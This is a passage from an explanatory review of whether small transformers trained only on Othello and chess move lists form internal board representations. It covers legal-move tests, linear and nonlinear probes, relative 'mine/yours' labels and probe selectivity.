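# Board-state world models in sequence models trained only on game moves

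## Othello, chess and models that learn from move lists

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in Othello, a board game played by two people with black and white discs. Its only input is a transcript of the moves so far, such as F5 D6 C3. It never receives a picture of the board or the rules, and at the start of training it has no information that F5 and F6 are neighbouring squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the network and found that it nearly always predicts legal moves. They also found that a probe, a separate classifier, could recover which squares are black, white or empty from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. The transcript doesn't list the colours of the discs. After F5 D6 C3, for example, the board has five black discs and two white ones, and two of the black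 discs began the game as white.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates the puzzle with a story from Kenneth Li. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside hears the calls but cannot see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves of its own, and nearly all of them are legal. Somebody then inspects its perch and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. When the friends rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. This would be hard to explain if the crow had only learned which calls tend to come early and which late.

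Researchers had been arguing over the same question about language models in general. On one view, a model that predicts the next word well has learned only surface statistics, which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that reflect no causal model of the process behind the data. In a blunt version given by Beckmann and Queloz, a language model is a huge n-gram model, which tallies how often each word follows the few words before it. On the other view, learning to predict can lead a network to build a world model, an internal representation of whatever produced the data. The difference matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

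It is hard to settle whether a model trained on ordinary text computes the state behind the text or only learns local correlations, because nobody can write down the process that produced the text. Anyone can do so for a board game. A list of chess moves fixes one exact position, so a researcher can check any claim about the hidden board, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for comparing network designs, relies on this. Even with games, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) still describes the dispute as a live debate. Part of the difficulty is that the two views are not cleanly opposed, since a large enough collection of local correlations, suitably combined, might amount to computing the board. The dispute also bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that "the world is its own best model", because these networks have no board to look at and yet appear to represent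 one internally.

### The rules of Othello

The board has 64 squares, with columns A to H from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. Rose (2005), in *Othello*, gives the standard rules. Black starts with discs on D5 and E4, White with discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it flanks at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player must then flip every flanked disc, in all directions, to their own colour. A player may pass only when no move would flip a disc. The game ends when the board is full or neither side has a move.

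Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a disc flips only if it lies in a direct line with the disc just placed, and flips set off no further flips.

A short opening from Rose's book shows what the rules do to a transcript. The moves are F5 F6 E6 F4.

| Move | Flipped | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black F5 | E5 | D5, E4, E5, F5 | D4 |
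| White F6 | E5 | D5, E4, F5 | D4, E5, F6 |
| Black E6 | E5 | D5, E4, E5, E6, F5 | D4, F6 |
| White F4 | E4, F5 | D5, E5, E6 | D4, E4, F4, F5, F6 |

Black placed the disc on F5, but three moves later it is white. The disc on E5 changes colour three times, although E5 never appears in the move list. A disc's present colour therefore depends on later moves and the discs around it, not only on the move that placed it. Occupancy is much easier to work out, because a square is occupied if it appears in the transcript or is one of the four central squares. Li and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. Occupancy is a linear function of the moves played, so it can be computed by adding up inputs, but the full black, white or empty state in general is not linear.

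Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, split legality into three conditions: the square must be empty, the disc must flank at least one opposing disc, and it must be that player's turn. Checking the first requires only the list of squares already played, while checking the second requires the colours of the discs. The third cannot be checked just by counting moves, because players normally alternate but sometimes have to pass. The 60 tokens that Li and colleagues use all stand for squares, so a pass leaves no entry in the list, and the moves before and after it belong to the same player.

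Chawla and colleagues write such a game as three objects: a starting board $B_0$, a validation rule $V$ that takes a board and gives the set of legal moves, and an update rule $U$ that takes a move and a board and gives the next board. After the move $m_k$ the board is

$$B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1}),$$

and the legal next moves are $V(B_k)$. A conventional Othello program does exactly this, one move at a time. The network receives only $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and has to predict $m_{k+1}$. Whether anything inside it corresponds to $B_k$, to $V$ or to $U$ is open until somebody looks, and evidence for one of the three is not automatically evidence for the others.

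Li and colleagues use a mirror image of the official Othello layout, which doesn't change the game but can make moves confusing to compare across papers. They list Black's legal first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, while the official rules give C4, D3, E6 and F5.

### Two ways of writing chess moves

Work on chess came first. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on lists of chess moves in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, which Li and colleagues name as a main motivation for their paper. A chess model's input depends on the notation, and the later studies use two different notations.

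Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives a move's starting square and then its destination, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is f1b5. Toshniwal and colleagues treat each square name as one token. The game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 becomes e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use the same scheme and note that it has no special marks for castling, check or checkmate. Only promotion, when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and turns into another piece, gets an extra mark. For example, a7a8q means that the pawn became a queen. A move therefore takes two tokens, or three with a promotion.

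Players normally write moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which gives the kind of piece and the destination, so the same bishop move is Bb5. Game databases store whole games in a format called PGN, which lists the SAN moves with move numbers, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

UCI does not name the piece being moved, so a model has to infer that the piece on f1 is a bishop from the starting position and everything that has happened on f1 since. SAN names the piece but omits the square it moves from. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a game that runs e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6, after which White begins a move with B, which could mean the bishop on c1 or the one on f1. They chose UCI to avoid this ambiguity. A researcher can give the model a game followed by "f1" and see which destination it predicts for that particular bishop.

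Chess is easier to track than Othello in one respect, because pieces never change colour. Beckmann and Queloz point out that one can read a black knight's position fairly directly from the move history. Chess is harder in other respects. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that to produce a legal move, a model has to get right whose turn it is, where all the pieces of both sides stand, which of the mover's pieces can legally move, and where the chosen piece can go. That last step depends on whether other pieces block the path and whether the move leaves the player's own king under attack. The state of a chess game also includes facts that the pieces on the board do not show, such as whether a player may still castle, a joint move of king and rook that the rules forbid once either piece has moved.

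### What a transformer does with a transcript

All the main models in this literature are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens, which are square names in Othello-GPT and single characters in Chess-GPT. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in both models), and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. Each position in the transcript then has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it.

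A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which looks up information at earlier positions. A head computes a query from the current position and compares it with a key from each earlier one. It then copies over a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by how well query and key match. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on the current position alone and combines what has arrived there. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps for position $t$ and layer $l$ as

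$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \text{Att}_l^h(x_t^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

where the sum runs over the heads $h$. The notation leaves it implicit that attention also reads the streams of earlier positions. After the last layer a final step converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. A causal mask keeps every position from reading later ones, so the model cannot peek at the answer.

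Training starts from random weights, including random vectors for the squares. The network predicts the next token at every position of a game, and gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This is the only training signal, so any geometry the square vectors end up with has to come from the move lists.

Othello-GPT uses the same eight layers for a transcript of three moves as for one of fifty-nine. The conventional program applies its update rule once per move, each time to the finished board from the move before. Othello-GPT cannot do this because, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, an attention head can read earlier positions only at its own depth. At layer 3 of move 40, a head can read what the streams of moves 1 to 39 contain at layer 3, but nothing that layers 4 to 8 add to them. If the board for move 39 is complete only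 at layer 6, the first five layers of move 40 cannot use it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a network that updated its board move by move would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, about 60.

So the model carries no board from one move to the next except as earlier activations that attention can read, and those often hold unfinished computations. Even unfinished, they seem to help with later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, in which training tunes the activations at each position only for that position's prediction, ignoring their use by later positions. The myopic model's activations carried much less information about the board. But it also trained less stably and never matched the ordinary model's performance, so some of the gap may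 just reflect a weaker network. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if later positions rely on what earlier ones have computed.

### Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT

Two families of models recur throughout the literature: Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained, and Chess-GPT, the usual name for a pair of models from Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024).

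| | Othello-GPT | Chess-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 8 or 16 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Size of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters (adjustable weights) | about 25 million | 25 or 50 million |
| One token is | a square | a character |
| Different tokens | 60 | 32 |
| Longest input | 59 moves | 1,023 characters |
| Games | 20 million random, or about 140,000 from championships | 16 million played by people on Lichess |

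These are tiny networks by current standards. Karvonen trained the smaller chess model in 72 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT in two versions, and the difference between them matters more than the shared name suggests. The synthetic data consist of legal but otherwise random moves. The championship data come from two online archives, with 7,605 and 132,921 games, of which four fifths went into training. Cao and colleagues describe the synthetic games as uniformly random legal play. On that description the ideal prediction after a transcript $s$ gives every legal move the same probability,

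$$P(x \mid s) = \frac{1}{|V(s)|} \quad \text{for each legal move } x,$$

where $|V(s)|$ is the number of legal moves, and gives every illegal move zero. A network can reach that ideal only by separating legal from illegal moves at every point of every game, and knowledge of good play is worth nothing to it. Championship players are trying to win. They hardly ever choose some legal moves, so a network that learns from their games has little reason to tell a terrible move from an illegal one, and it has under one per cent as many games to learn from. When the two versions behave differently, the kind of game and the number of games are both candidate explanations.

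Karvonen suspected that the number of games was responsible. Chess offered a way to test this, since the public Lichess database holds far more human games than any Othello archive. A set of 16 million Lichess games is about 120 times the size of the larger of the two Othello championship collections. (Karvonen's paper also gives 16 million as the size of the synthetic Othello set, but Li and colleagues' own figure is 20 million.) The test can't isolate the effect of data set size, because the game and the notation change too.

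The chess and Othello models differ most in their input format. Chess-GPT reads PGN text one character at a time, including the move numbers and spaces, and predicts the next character. A knight move such as Nf3 takes three predictions, and the first already determines that a knight will move. The input is limited to 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns, or 184 individual moves. In longer games, the earliest moves no longer fit, so the input lacks some of the information needed to determine where the pieces are.

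## What legal moves alone can show

The simplest way to test a game model is to give it a transcript and check whether the move it predicts is legal, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Toshniwal and colleagues adapted this test to individual pieces. They gave a model a game in UCI notation, followed by the square of one piece, and took the model's next prediction as that piece's destination.

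### Prompting a chess model with a square

Their example is the game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by f1. White's bishop is on f1, and because the e2 pawn has moved, the bishop can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, but nowhere else. In the actual game it went to b5. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model was not tracking which kind of piece is on f1, since g1 is empty but a bishop cannot move sideways. A prediction of g2 would be consistent with how a bishop moves, but White's own pawn is on that square.

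A table of frequencies could probably get this example right, because bishops leave f1 for the same few squares in many games. Toshniwal and colleagues used a harder test, with 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game. None of the transcripts leading to these positions appeared in the training data. They left out pawns, and for each position they tested a 12-layer transformer on the piece that the player moved next, and then on another piece that could legally have moved.

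| Training games | Legal, piece actually moved | Legal, another piece | Wrong kind of piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The last three columns count errors in the 1,000 prompts about the piece actually moved. Each prompt had about five legal destinations, so a random guess among the 64 squares would be right roughly 8% of the time.

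With the largest training set, the model almost never treated a bishop as a rook or a knight, a mistake it can avoid by following one piece through the transcript. Errors involving blocked paths or exposed kings, which it can avoid only by combining the positions of several pieces, fell much more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may partly mimic the training games here without having learned a general method. That would also help to explain why it did worse on pieces that the player chose not to move. In one such case, Black's king was in check and the queen's only legal move was to block on c7, but the model predicted c6. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because king moves are a common source of errors, and kings made up 318 of the 1,000 prompts about other pieces but only 130 of the prompts about the piece moved.

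Predicting where a piece will go depends on both knowledge of the board and knowledge of what players tend to do. To separate them, Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version on transcripts in which 15% of the moves included a letter for the kind of piece. They then ended prompts with a letter, such as N for knight, and checked whether the model named a square from which that kind of piece could move. After the six moves above, the right answers for N are f3 and b1. The model was right every time for the kind of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time for another kind. This is a more direct test of piece tracking, but the letters in the training text gave the model information that a bare list of moves does not contain.

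### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

When Othello-GPT is trained on synthetic games, its top prediction, the square it gives the highest probability, is illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues measured this at every step of games held out of training. The rate is 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same synthetic data, and all of them made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time.

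When Yuan and Søgaard had the same models produce two moves at once, error rates rose to about 3% to 6%. The reason is unclear. If a model adds its first move to the transcript, its second move is just another one-move prediction, and it gets fewer than 0.1% of those wrong. The increase may therefore depend on how Yuan and Søgaard generated the second move.

To test whether the network could have memorised the games, Li and colleagues made a new training set of 20 million games that left out every game beginning with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves in their layout. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on this set still made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time on test transcripts it had never seen.

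That is good evidence against stored transcripts. Li and colleagues acknowledge, however, that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some test boards may have occurred in training. They reply that the network could not have memorised the boards themselves because it sees only moves. A bigger limitation is that the test removes only an opening. C5 still appears later in other training games, and discs flip in the same way whichever square Black takes first. A network that had learned many local rules about which moves tend to follow which others might therefore do about as well on the test as one that computes the board.

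Karvonen ran a simpler check on Chess-GPT. In a random sample of 100 games that the model played, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn (20 individual moves). Yet 99.8% of the 16-layer version's moves are legal, as are 99.6% of the 8-layer version's. So most of the model's legal moves come in games that it cannot be reproducing from memory, although here too a position from the training games may recur through a different sequence of moves.

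Chess-GPT also plays reasonably well. Against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, a standard chess program, the 16-layer model had a win rate of 64% and the 8-layer model 46%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen puts that level of Stockfish at about 1300 Elo, the rating scale used for chess players, while the games in the training data average 1690. Winning takes more than legal moves, since a player who picks them at random will soon lose material. But the win rate is a poor measure of whether the model represents the board correctly. In a separate set of 5,000 games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model won 16.7% of the points, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that a model trained to continue human games treats a random opening as weak play and continues in the same style. If so, the model can play badly even when it represents the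 position accurately.

### Cumulative Connect-4

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can make legal moves at a high rate without any knowledge of the board. Its example is a variant of Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid. The grid has seven columns, each holding up to $n$ discs. Play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The state of the game is therefore just the number of discs in each column.

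Now take a model that ignores the transcript and gives each column a probability of one seventh. It has no information about the board whatever. Yet every guess it makes is legal as long as no column is full. A column can hold any number of discs from 0 to $n$, and only one of those $n+1$ possibilities is full, so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

With the usual six rows of Connect-4, every column has room in about 34% of states. With 1,000 rows, the share is 99.3%. Even in the remaining states, the model usually guesses a column with room, so its average rate of legal moves over all states is $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ rows, or about 99.9% with 1,000 rows, which is slightly better than Chess-GPT's.

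There is a sound argument for testing next moves. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one, at every point in every possible game, then it can produce exactly the games that the rules allow. But a model can nearly meet this condition without having nearly recovered the rules, as the blind model shows. In this game a move is illegal only when its column is full, and states with a full column are a very small share of those a test averages over.

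### How far Othello and chess escape the objection

In Othello and chess, most moves are illegal in almost every position. At the start of an Othello game, only 4 of the 60 possible tokens are legal, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time, close to the untrained network's rate. The legal share is even smaller in chess if each complete move is one token. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models of this kind with 1,970 possible outputs, of which usually no more than a few dozen are legal. The blind strategy from cumulative Connect-4 would fail immediately in either game.

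An Othello model could do better by tracking only which squares are occupied and always picking an empty square next to a disc. In the starting position, twelve empty squares surround the four discs and four of them are legal moves, so this rule is right a third of the time. Other shortcuts would presumably raise that figure, but it is hard to see how they could reach 99.99% without doing something very like working out the colours. This is an argument from implausibility, and it is weaker for the championship model, which is wrong about once in twenty predictions.

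The usual score is also lenient because it counts only the top prediction. A model that is uncertain about the board can still predict a move that would be legal on most of the possible boards. Toshniwal and colleagues also used a stricter measure. If a piece had five legal destinations, they took the model's five most probable squares and counted how many were legal. The best ordinary model scored 97.7% on the usual measure and 85.6% on the stricter one. Some of that gap is probably due to the human training games, in which some legal moves hardly ever occur.

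Even a perfect list of legal moves would leave part of the state undetermined. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* points out that some Othello squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a model could predict the next move optimally without representing them. For a chess example, take the game that ended in h7h6 and add four moves: h1g1 c6b8 g1h1 b8c6. White's rook and Black's knight have each moved away and returned, so every piece stands where it did before and White has the same legal moves. But White has lost the right to castle with that rook because it has moved. This doesn't affect the legal moves while the bishop on f1 blocks castling. Once the bishop leaves, castling may be legal in the original game but is illegal in the extended one. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of later moves, and Balogh and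 Jelasity look for legal games that push a model into breaking the rules, since an average over ordinary games could easily miss such failures.

Behavioural tests can, however, reveal more than a count of legal moves. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs, so the models had never seen a player respond to one. Removing a whole kind of situation is more demanding than removing an opening, as Li and colleagues did. They then looked for pairs of positions in which the king is in check and the same piece, on the same square, has the same two quiet moves, A and B. On one board, A answers the check and B leaves the king under attack, and on the other the reverse is true. A model passes only if it prefers the legal move on both boards. A model that always prefers the same move scores zero, however common that move is in ordinary games, and choosing at random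 on each board would score 25%.

The smallest of these models, with 9.7 million parameters, passed on 65% of the pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, on 78%. Models with normal training passed on 93% to 97%. The 18,701 pairs come from 1,162 games, so they overlap heavily. When Marosi and Antal used each game at most once, the models trained without any checks passed on 57% to 72%, which is somewhat lower but still far above 25%. The models probably learned this ability from ordinary play, in which people constantly avoid moving their king onto an attacked square.

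A plain count of legal moves would have made these models look much worse. When a knight gave check, the smallest model put only 57% of its probability on legal replies, yet in the paired test it often ranked the legal move above the illegal one. Legality rates can therefore understate what a model has learned about the position as well as overstate it. The paired test shows that the models' preferences depend on the position in some way, but not that the models compute the whole board. Each transcript ends with the move that gives check, so a model might learn which king moves to avoid from that move and a few nearby pieces.

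## Reading the board out of the network's activations

Testing a network's predicted moves does not show whether it represents the whole board, so researchers also examine its activations. Their main tool is the probe, which uses the activations to predict what is on a given square. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains, so the training adds no information about the board to the network. An ordinary Othello program replays each transcript to provide the correct answers.

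### Linear and two-layer probes

The simplest probe is linear. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position of the transcript after one of the layers, which is a list of 512 numbers. For a single square, the probe is

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with 3 rows and 512 columns. Each row stands for one possible content of the square (black, white or empty) and gives it a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. Since each row is itself a list of 512 numbers, one can picture it as a direction in the space of activations, and the score as a measure of how far the activations point that way. Reading a whole board takes 64 of these probes, with 192 directions between them.

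A two-layer probe has an extra step:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)).$$

Here $W_2$ computes a set of weighted sums, the probe's hidden units. The ReLU function sets every negative sum to zero, and $W_1$ combines the results. This extra step lets the probe detect whether two quantities agree, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

Both kinds of probe learn by gradient descent, as the network did. Li and colleagues trained them on the activations from each of Othello-GPT's eight layers, using 80% of their examples, and measured errors on the other 20%. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, because on average about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers.

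| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A network with random weights still passes the moves along in scrambled form, so a probe can recover some information from them. The error rate of about 26% is close to what one would get by knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colour of each disc at random. With 53% of squares occupied, half of those guesses would be wrong, for an error rate of 26.5%. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represents the board at all, the representation is not a simple linear one.

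The two-layer probes gave very different results. On the synthetic network, their error rate fell steadily from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. On the untrained network, it was between 25.4% and 26.4% at every layer. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, and the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the differences.

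Li and colleagues also looked at how long each square had been in its current state. Two-layer probes with a moderate number of hidden units were most accurate when a square's contents had lasted for some time, but not too long. The researchers suggest that a period of uncertainty surrounds each change to the board, and that the network loses some older information as the game goes on.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

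Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels, so that their probes classify each square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. In the opening F5 F6 E6 F4, for example, the disc on D5 stays black throughout, but its label in this relative encoding changes with every move. It is "mine" at the start, when Black is to move, "yours" after F5, and "mine" again after F6.

With these labels, linear probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly in 1,000 test games. In the same comparison, linear probes with black, white and empty labels never got above 75.0%, and the more complex two-layer probes peaked at 98.7%.

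Much of the board is readable early in the network. The relative probe is already 90.9% accurate at the first point where Nanda and colleagues report its accuracy. That point must come after the first layer, because before that layer a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time.

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Take an occupied square, and suppose that the activations contain two quantities that a linear probe can read. The first, $m$, is $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. The second, $t$, is $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

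$$c = m \cdot t.$$

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | $m$ | $t$ | $m \cdot t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Black |
| Black | Opponent | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | White |
| White | Player to move | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | White |
| White | Opponent | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | Black |

Plotting $m$ against $t$ puts the four cases at the corners of a square, with the two black cases diagonally opposite each other. No straight line can separate the black corners from the white ones. If some linear score $am + bt + k$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one, the two black scores would add up to $2k$, and so would the two white scores. Then $k$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

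If the four cases are about equally common, neither $m$ nor $t$ alone carries any information about colour. A linear probe trained on black and white labels would then have close to chance accuracy on occupied squares. If it still recognised every empty square, it would be right about 73.5% of the time overall, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues observed.

A two-layer probe doesn't have this problem, because for these values

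$$m \cdot t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|m+t| - |m-t|\big),$$

and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLU terms, $|u| = \text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-u)$. Four hidden units are therefore enough to work out the colour of one square. The two-layer probes of Li and colleagues were probably doing something like this, combining two facts that the network already held in linear form. If so, Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board, but the nonlinearity was in their probe and their choice of labels.

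The relative encoding also suits the task, because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and the same rule applies to each player. A legal move must trap discs that are "yours" between the new disc and another that is "mine". A network that encoded discs as black and white would need two versions of this rule, one for each player.

Black and white seem the obvious labels to a person, and Nanda and colleagues describe the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They also give an example from physics. If a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them, that neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural because the law of gravitation uses the square. On this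 view, whether a representation is linear depends on which quantity one chooses to measure.

Nanda and colleagues' labels also have a minor flaw. They switch "mine" and "yours" at every position in the transcript, which does not record passes, so after a single pass the labels would be reversed for the player who is actually to move. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate near the end of the game, when passes are most likely, and the labels may account for some of this. They offer other explanations, such as the network having simpler ways to find legal moves when the board is nearly full. Chawla and colleagues use the same three labels, with a separate linear probe for each square, to study networks trained on altered versions of Othello.

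### Chess-GPT's board and its estimate of skill

A chess square can be empty or hold one of 12 types of piece, six for each side, so each linear probe had 13 outputs instead of three. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which had been in Chess-GPT's training data.

| Network | Squares correct | Skill group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
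| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The 75% figure for untrained networks overstates how well the probe can read the board from them, because many squares on a chessboard are empty and these are the easiest to get right. Karvonen also reports F1 scores for each kind of piece. An F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the pieces of that kind and rarely reports one that isn't there. For the opponent's bishops, the score is 0.996 in the trained 16-layer network and 0.480 in the untrained one. Across all kinds of piece, the scores are at least 0.97 in both trained networks and at most 0.69 in the untrained ones.

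Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in using relative labels, but the chess result does not show that Chess-GPT encodes pieces as mine and yours. Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would have worked just as well if the network had encoded white and black directly. Balogh and Jelasity used absolute colours for their own chess models and report accuracies comparable to Karvonen's, and in some cases better. Chess pieces, unlike Othello discs, never change colour, so a chess network has less to gain from tracking ownership relative to the player to move.

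The probes recover the board most accurately at layer 6 of the 8-layer model, but they don't reach a similar accuracy in the 16-layer model until layer 12. Training rewards only the final prediction, so the larger model is under no pressure to complete the board by layer 6 and use the remaining ten layers to choose a move.

The skill probe predicts how strong a player is, which the board doesn't show. People of different strengths play different moves in the same position, so a network can predict human moves more accurately by estimating the players' strength. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. This was a weak test because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess would usually be close. The scores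 in the table come from an easier but clearer task, distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

Probes on the trained networks are about 20 percentage points more accurate on this task than probes on the untrained ones, which is good evidence that training produced information about skill. The skill probes are most accurate at the last layer, unlike the board probes. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it predicts. In untrained networks, the skill probes become more accurate in deeper layers even though those layers have learned nothing, and this remains unexplained.

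Karvonen also applied the skill probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This gives limited support to Karvonen's suggestion that Chess-GPT treats a random opening as weak play, because the probe was trained on ordinary human games, which look very different from games with random openings.

### How much of the work the probe does

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the network. In an extreme case, a large network used as a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board state itself. It would score almost 100% even if the original network had encoded only the moves.

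Li and colleagues' test on an untrained network rules out this extreme case for their probes, because the untrained activations also contain information about the moves, yet the two-layer probes could not recover the board from them. The test doesn't rule out that the network computes most of the board state and the probe computes the rest, as probably happens with the product of $m$ and $t$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about the nonlinear probes and regards it as settled by the linear ones of Nanda and colleagues. That seems mostly right, because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations and cannot multiply quantities or apply the flipping rule. Nanda and colleagues' own untrained baseline adds little support, though, because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is lower than a probe would get by always answering "empty", so Li and colleagues'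 figures are the better comparison.

Researchers who study language models had already debated how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on a second task with random labels. The probe can learn these labels only by itself, because they correspond to nothing that the network has represented. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, gives their measure as

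$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with low selectivity does well on both the real task and the control task, so its success on the real one may come from its own capacity to learn. When Hewitt and Liang compared probes that identify parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy. Their control randomises the labels but keeps the trained network. Li and colleagues instead used a randomised network with the true labels.

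*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against choosing probes for selectivity, because doing so just favours probes that are bad at memorising. It also argues that a simple probe is more likely than a complex one to mislead a researcher about what a network has learned, because it can miss information that is there.

Othello-GPT gives some support to both sides. A researcher who had used only linear probes with black and white labels would have wrongly concluded that the network barely represents the board. The more powerful two-layer probe found the information but gave the wrong impression of how the network stores it, which a linear probe with better labels corrected. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels.

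Even a perfect probe score does not show whether the network uses the board information the probe decodes. That information could be a by-product that plays no part in predicting moves. To find out, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations while the network runs.

### How much of the board is predictable without flips

A score can also be high because the task is easier than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score that one could get from a restricted description of the input, which leaves out the computation of interest. The ceiling is the best score that one could get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and Garg measures how much of it a probe recovers:

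$$U_H = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For Othello, all three scores are accuracies. A $U_H$ of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor, and a $U_H$ of 1 means it recovers everything the input determines. The ceiling in Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

Garg built three descriptions of an Othello game and trained classifiers on them without using Othello-GPT. The first contains only the square's location and the move number. The second also includes whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds which player, if any, has played on the square, and how long ago. The third description amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped.

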